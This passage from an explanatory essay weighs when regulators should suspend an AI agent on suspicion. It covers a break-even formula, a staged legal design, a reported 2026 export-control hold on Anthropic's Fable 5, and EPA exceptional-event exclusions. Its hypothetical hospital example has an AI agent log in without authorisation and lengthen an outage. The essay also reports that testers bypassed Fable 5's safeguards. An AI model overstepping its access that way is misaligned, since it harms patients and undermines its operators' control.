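| Suspension costs $60 million a week instead of $20 million, whether or not the agent is responsible | 60% |
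| The regulator removes only the agent's administrator access, which costs $5 million a week and prevents four-fifths of the harm | 6% |

If harm doubles each week, the four-week total is $1.2 billion instead of $320 million. With constant harm, the break-even is 20% however long the inquiry takes, but with doubling harm it falls as the inquiry gets longer, to below 1% at eight weeks. Permanent harm is also a reason to act early, but restraint can do permanent damage too, for instance by bankrupting a small company that did nothing wrong.

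Suspending the agent also hurts people who depend on it, such as patients whose hospital uses it to check drug doses. Suspension prevents $100 million of harm a week, not counting the harm it causes. If suspension caused more harm than it prevented, the regulator should leave the agent running, even if certain that the agent was responsible, and look for a narrower restraint like the one in the last row.

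Often h has no agreed money value, but the break-even depends only on the ratio of h to c. Officials can therefore ask how many times worse a week of unchecked harm is than a week of needless restraint. The break-even is 50% if the two are equally bad and 10% if the harm is nine times worse.

Officials can also use the formula to find how large h must be to justify acting first. If p is 0.3 and c is $20 million, h must be above about $47 million a week. If suspending a chatbot would prevent 500 severe crises a week, officials only have to decide whether preventing one is worth more than about $93,000, which many people could agree on even if they could never agree on an exact value.

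Leaving out the value altogether is riskier. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026). The agency says the estimates are too uncertain and that it still considers health. But its new rule on power-plant turbines still included a dollar estimate of industry's costs, and the law professor Richard Revesz argues that benefits without a dollar value are easier to ignore. In the formula, treating h as zero raises the break-even to 100%, so officials would never act on a suspicion.

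### A design in three stages

A single causal test can't suit a report, a suspension and a fine, because the consequences of a mistake differ so much. If a report takes $500 of staff time and gives an early warning worth $50,000 when the agent is responsible, it is worth filing once the probability that the agent is responsible exceeds about 1%. By contrast, there is little reason to impose a fine before the facts are established, because a fine in the first week prevents no more harm than one in the tenth, as long as the company expects to be fined and can still pay.

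A law could therefore require more evidence of the cause at each stage. The periods in this table are illustrative.

| | Notice | Hold | Lasting restriction or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal test** | The system was active, or a listed event occurred | A plausible link | A finding that the system contributed; fault as well for a fine |
| **Who decides** | The company that runs or developed the system | A senior official at the regulator, with review by a judge within a week | A tribunal that has heard both sides |
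| **How long** | Due within 72 hours | Four weeks, with at most two renewals | Until the company fixes the fault, with a yearly review |
| **What ends it** | The regulator closes the case or opens an inquiry | Expiry, a fix, evidence that clears the system, or a finding | A fix that outsiders have checked, or a successful appeal |

As in American drug trials, filing a notice would not be an admission that the company's product had caused the harm. Few officials could defend an exact value of p for the hold, so the test could instead be whether the evidence makes the link reasonably likely, the standard Article 73 of the EU's AI Act uses for reports. The official would also have to explain why the likely harm outweighs the burden of the restraint, and limit the restraint to the suspected function where possible.

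In the earlier example of the seven-hour hospital outage, the hospital and the developer would both file notices. The agent's unauthorised login would be enough evidence for the regulator to take away its administrator access that morning, but not to fine anyone. The investigation took six weeks, so the regulator would have to renew the hold once. After the finding, a tribunal could bar the agent from restarting servers until the developer had fixed it, and make the developer pay for the six hours the agent had added to the outage.

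### The hold on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed a hold with few of these limits on two of Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the order to a legal power to set "interim controls" on emerging technologies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes it as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

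The suspicion was that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to hack as well as Mythos could. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that this suspicion came from Amazon, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that five other companies testing the release had also bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic answered that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. If that is right, h was close to zero, because taking Fable away would have left attackers with equally good tools. But the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so Anthropic couldn't answer the case against it point by point.

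The hold lasted only 18 days. The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again in its last week, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. The case ended in a bargain instead of a finding, and a company losing revenue every week may accept conditions that the evidence doesn't justify. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law.

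### Letting the company disprove the link

Some rules start from a measured result and let the company show that something else caused it. The EU's presumptions about defective products work this way, as does OpenAI's internal rule that staff pause an activity unless they can quickly show that an alert is false.

American air-pollution permits contain a similar defence. A factory that exceeds certain emission limits can escape enforcement by showing that an emergency caused the excess. National Law Review's *EPA Reinstates Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Provision* (2026) quotes the definition of an emergency, which covers sudden and reasonably unforeseeable events beyond the factory's control that make the excess emissions unavoidable. EPA abolished this defence in 2023, a court overturned that decision in 2025, and EPA restored the old text in May 2026.

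This arrangement suits AI companies fairly well because they hold most of the logs. A developer could end a hold early by showing that ransomware had caused the outage and that its agent had worked normally. But the developer also chooses which logs to show, so the regulator would need the power to demand the rest.

### Wildfire smoke and clean-air records

The most heavily used exclusion of this kind concerns air quality across whole cities. The EPA judges an area by its measured pollution, regardless of who produced it. For ozone, the main ingredient of smog, regulators take the fourth-highest daily reading at each monitor in each year and average those readings over three years. If the average is above 70 parts per billion, the area is in "nonattainment" and must tighten controls on local polluters.

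Since 2007, states have been able to ask EPA to leave out readings affected by "exceptional events". Public Health Watch's *What is the exceptional events rule* (2023) describes how Senator Jim Inhofe fought for years to get this exclusion into the Clean Air Act. EPA's *Redline/Strikeout of Proposed Rule Changes* (2016) defines such an event by three conditions:

1. There is a clear causal relationship between the event and the high reading.
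2. Nobody could reasonably have controlled or prevented the event.
3. The event was natural, or was a human activity unlikely to happen again in the same place.

A few days can decide whether an area passes. Suppose a monitor's fourth-highest readings for each of three years are 69, 70 and 75. The average is 71.3, which is too high. If EPA leaves out some smoky days in the third year and that year's fourth-highest reading drops to 71, the average is exactly 70 and the area passes.

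Peterson, Bergin and colleagues, in *Revealed*, counted how often regulators used the exclusion between 2016 and 2023. Local agencies noted almost 700 events, and EPA adjusted the data for 139 of them, in more than 70 counties across 20 states. EPA did not necessarily reject the rest, because since 2016 it has advised agencies to apply only when the exclusion could affect a regulatory decision. Agencies flagged 19 wildfires as possible exceptional events in 2016 and 65 in 2020. EPA removed 236 days of data because of wildfires and 121 because of high winds, with a day counted once for each county where it was removed. It removed 166 days in California alone, according to EHS Daily Advisor (2023).

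### Detroit's smoky days

The Detroit area missed its 2021 deadline for meeting the ozone standard. In January 2023, Michigan asked EPA to exclude ozone readings from two days in June 2022 because of smoke from Canadian wildfires. Without those readings, the area met the standard, and EPA (2023) suspended the requirement to submit several pollution-control plans.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. E&E News' *Court backs EPA’s use of compliance waiver for Detroit smog* (2025) calls the suit a rare legal challenge. In December 2025, the court upheld the exclusion but cancelled Detroit's new status because Michigan had not met the requirement for reasonably available pollution controls (ELR, *Sierra Club v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2025).

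Michigan then asked EPA to exclude readings from four days in the summer of 2023. Headwaters Wire's *EPA finds Detroit area met 2015 ozone standards by 2024 deadline* (2026) reports that EPA agreed and ruled in November 2026 that the area had met its 2024 deadline. Critics had objected that Michigan applied two and a half years after the smoke, and that the smoke was not the "proximate cause" of the high readings because most of the ozone came from local sources. EPA replied that Michigan had filed within three months of the court's ruling and that the weight of the evidence showed a clear causal relationship.

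Both sides could be right about the cause. Suppose local traffic and industry produce 60 parts per billion on a hot day and smoke adds 15, for a total of 75. Removing either source would have kept the reading below 70, so each is a but-for cause, even though local sources produced 80% of the ozone. The exclusion removes the whole reading, so the local pollution is excused along with the smoke.

### Does the exclusion hollow out the standard?

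Defenders of the exclusion reasonably argue that a regulator in Detroit can't put out a fire in Canada, and that stricter rules for Detroit's factories wouldn't reduce the smoke. Similarly, a central bank can't produce more oil by raising interest rates.

But smoke harms people's lungs whether or not anyone could have prevented it. Planet Detroit (2025) reports that one of the city's monitors has recorded ozone above the standard for a decade, in a neighbourhood with some of Michigan's highest rates of hospital treatment for asthma. The exclusion makes sense if the standard is meant to hold local polluters to a fair limit, but if it is meant to limit what people breathe, more smoke is a reason to cut local pollution further, since that is the part a city can control. Much of the dispute comes from using one number for both purposes.

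A natural event can qualify as exceptional however often it happens, because only human activities have to be unlikely to recur. Critics also argue that wildfires have become too frequent to qualify, as the law firm Spencer Fane (2025) reports. Peterson and colleagues found that industry had pressed for exclusions in more than half of the states that obtained them, sometimes as the only party to speak publicly. EPA requires areas with repeated events to plan how they will warn the public and limit the pollution, but such a plan does not replace meeting the standard.

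Demand for exclusions may grow as standards tighten. In June 2026, a court upheld a reduction in the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. National Law Review's *EPA’s Lower PM2.5 NAAQS Survives D.C. Circuit Review* (2026) notes that Texas officials identified ten counties with monitors above the new limit. The officials recommended treating some counties as meeting the limit, citing exceptional events, foreign emissions or other technical considerations.

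An AI rule with a similar exclusion could hide the same kind of shared responsibility. Suppose ransomware shuts down a hospital's records for an hour, and an AI agent's failed repairs extend the outage to seven hours. If the developer can have the whole outage excluded, the six hours the agent added are not counted. Excluding only the first hour would avoid this. The regulator could also publish the totals with and without exclusions, and stop excluding any cause that recurs every year.

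### How holds can go wrong

A hold can become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. An official who lifts one gets the blame if people are then hurt, but doesn't bear the cost of keeping it. At $20 million a week, a four-week hold costs $80 million, but renewing it for a year brings the total to about $1 billion. Automatic expiry helps only if each renewal requires new evidence. The government could also compensate companies for mistaken holds, which would make it bear the cost c in the formula. But officials might then be too reluctant to order holds to prevent harms that don't appear in any budget.

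A low standard of proof also makes sabotage easier. In the hospital example, an attacker or rival would only have to make the agent look 20% likely to be responsible. Suppose a competitor would gain $10 million a week from a four-week hold and could stage a convincing incident for $1 million. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $390 million to make this unprofitable on average. Staged incidents also make genuine ones weaker evidence. If p is 0.3 when no incidents are staged, it falls below the break-even of 0.2 once more than a third of them are.

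Companies with commercial interests can also make honest accusations. Amazon, whose findings preceded the hold on Fable 5, told Fox Business that governments often seek its advice on security risks, and nothing public suggests it acted in bad faith. Still, an official should know who supplied the evidence and have someone else repeat the test before a hold begins, or within days of its start if the danger is urgent. Keeping the hold narrow also gives a competitor less to gain from making an accusation.

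The hold may also target the wrong system. People tend to stop looking once they think they have found the cause, so the real one can keep doing damage. If the delay in finding it adds $30 million a week to the cost of a mistaken hold, c rises from $20 million to $50 million and the break-even from 20% to about 38%, so a 30% suspicion no longer justifies a hold.

If the outages are frequent, though, the hold provides evidence. Suppose that with the agent suspended, outages have a 10% chance of continuing through the first week if the agent was responsible, and 90% if it wasn't. If they continue, the probability that the agent was responsible drops from 30% to about 5%, and the regulator should lift the hold and look for another cause. If they stop, it rises to about 79%. The regulator learns this only if it keeps counting outages during the hold, and after a single incident there may be no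 further outages to count.
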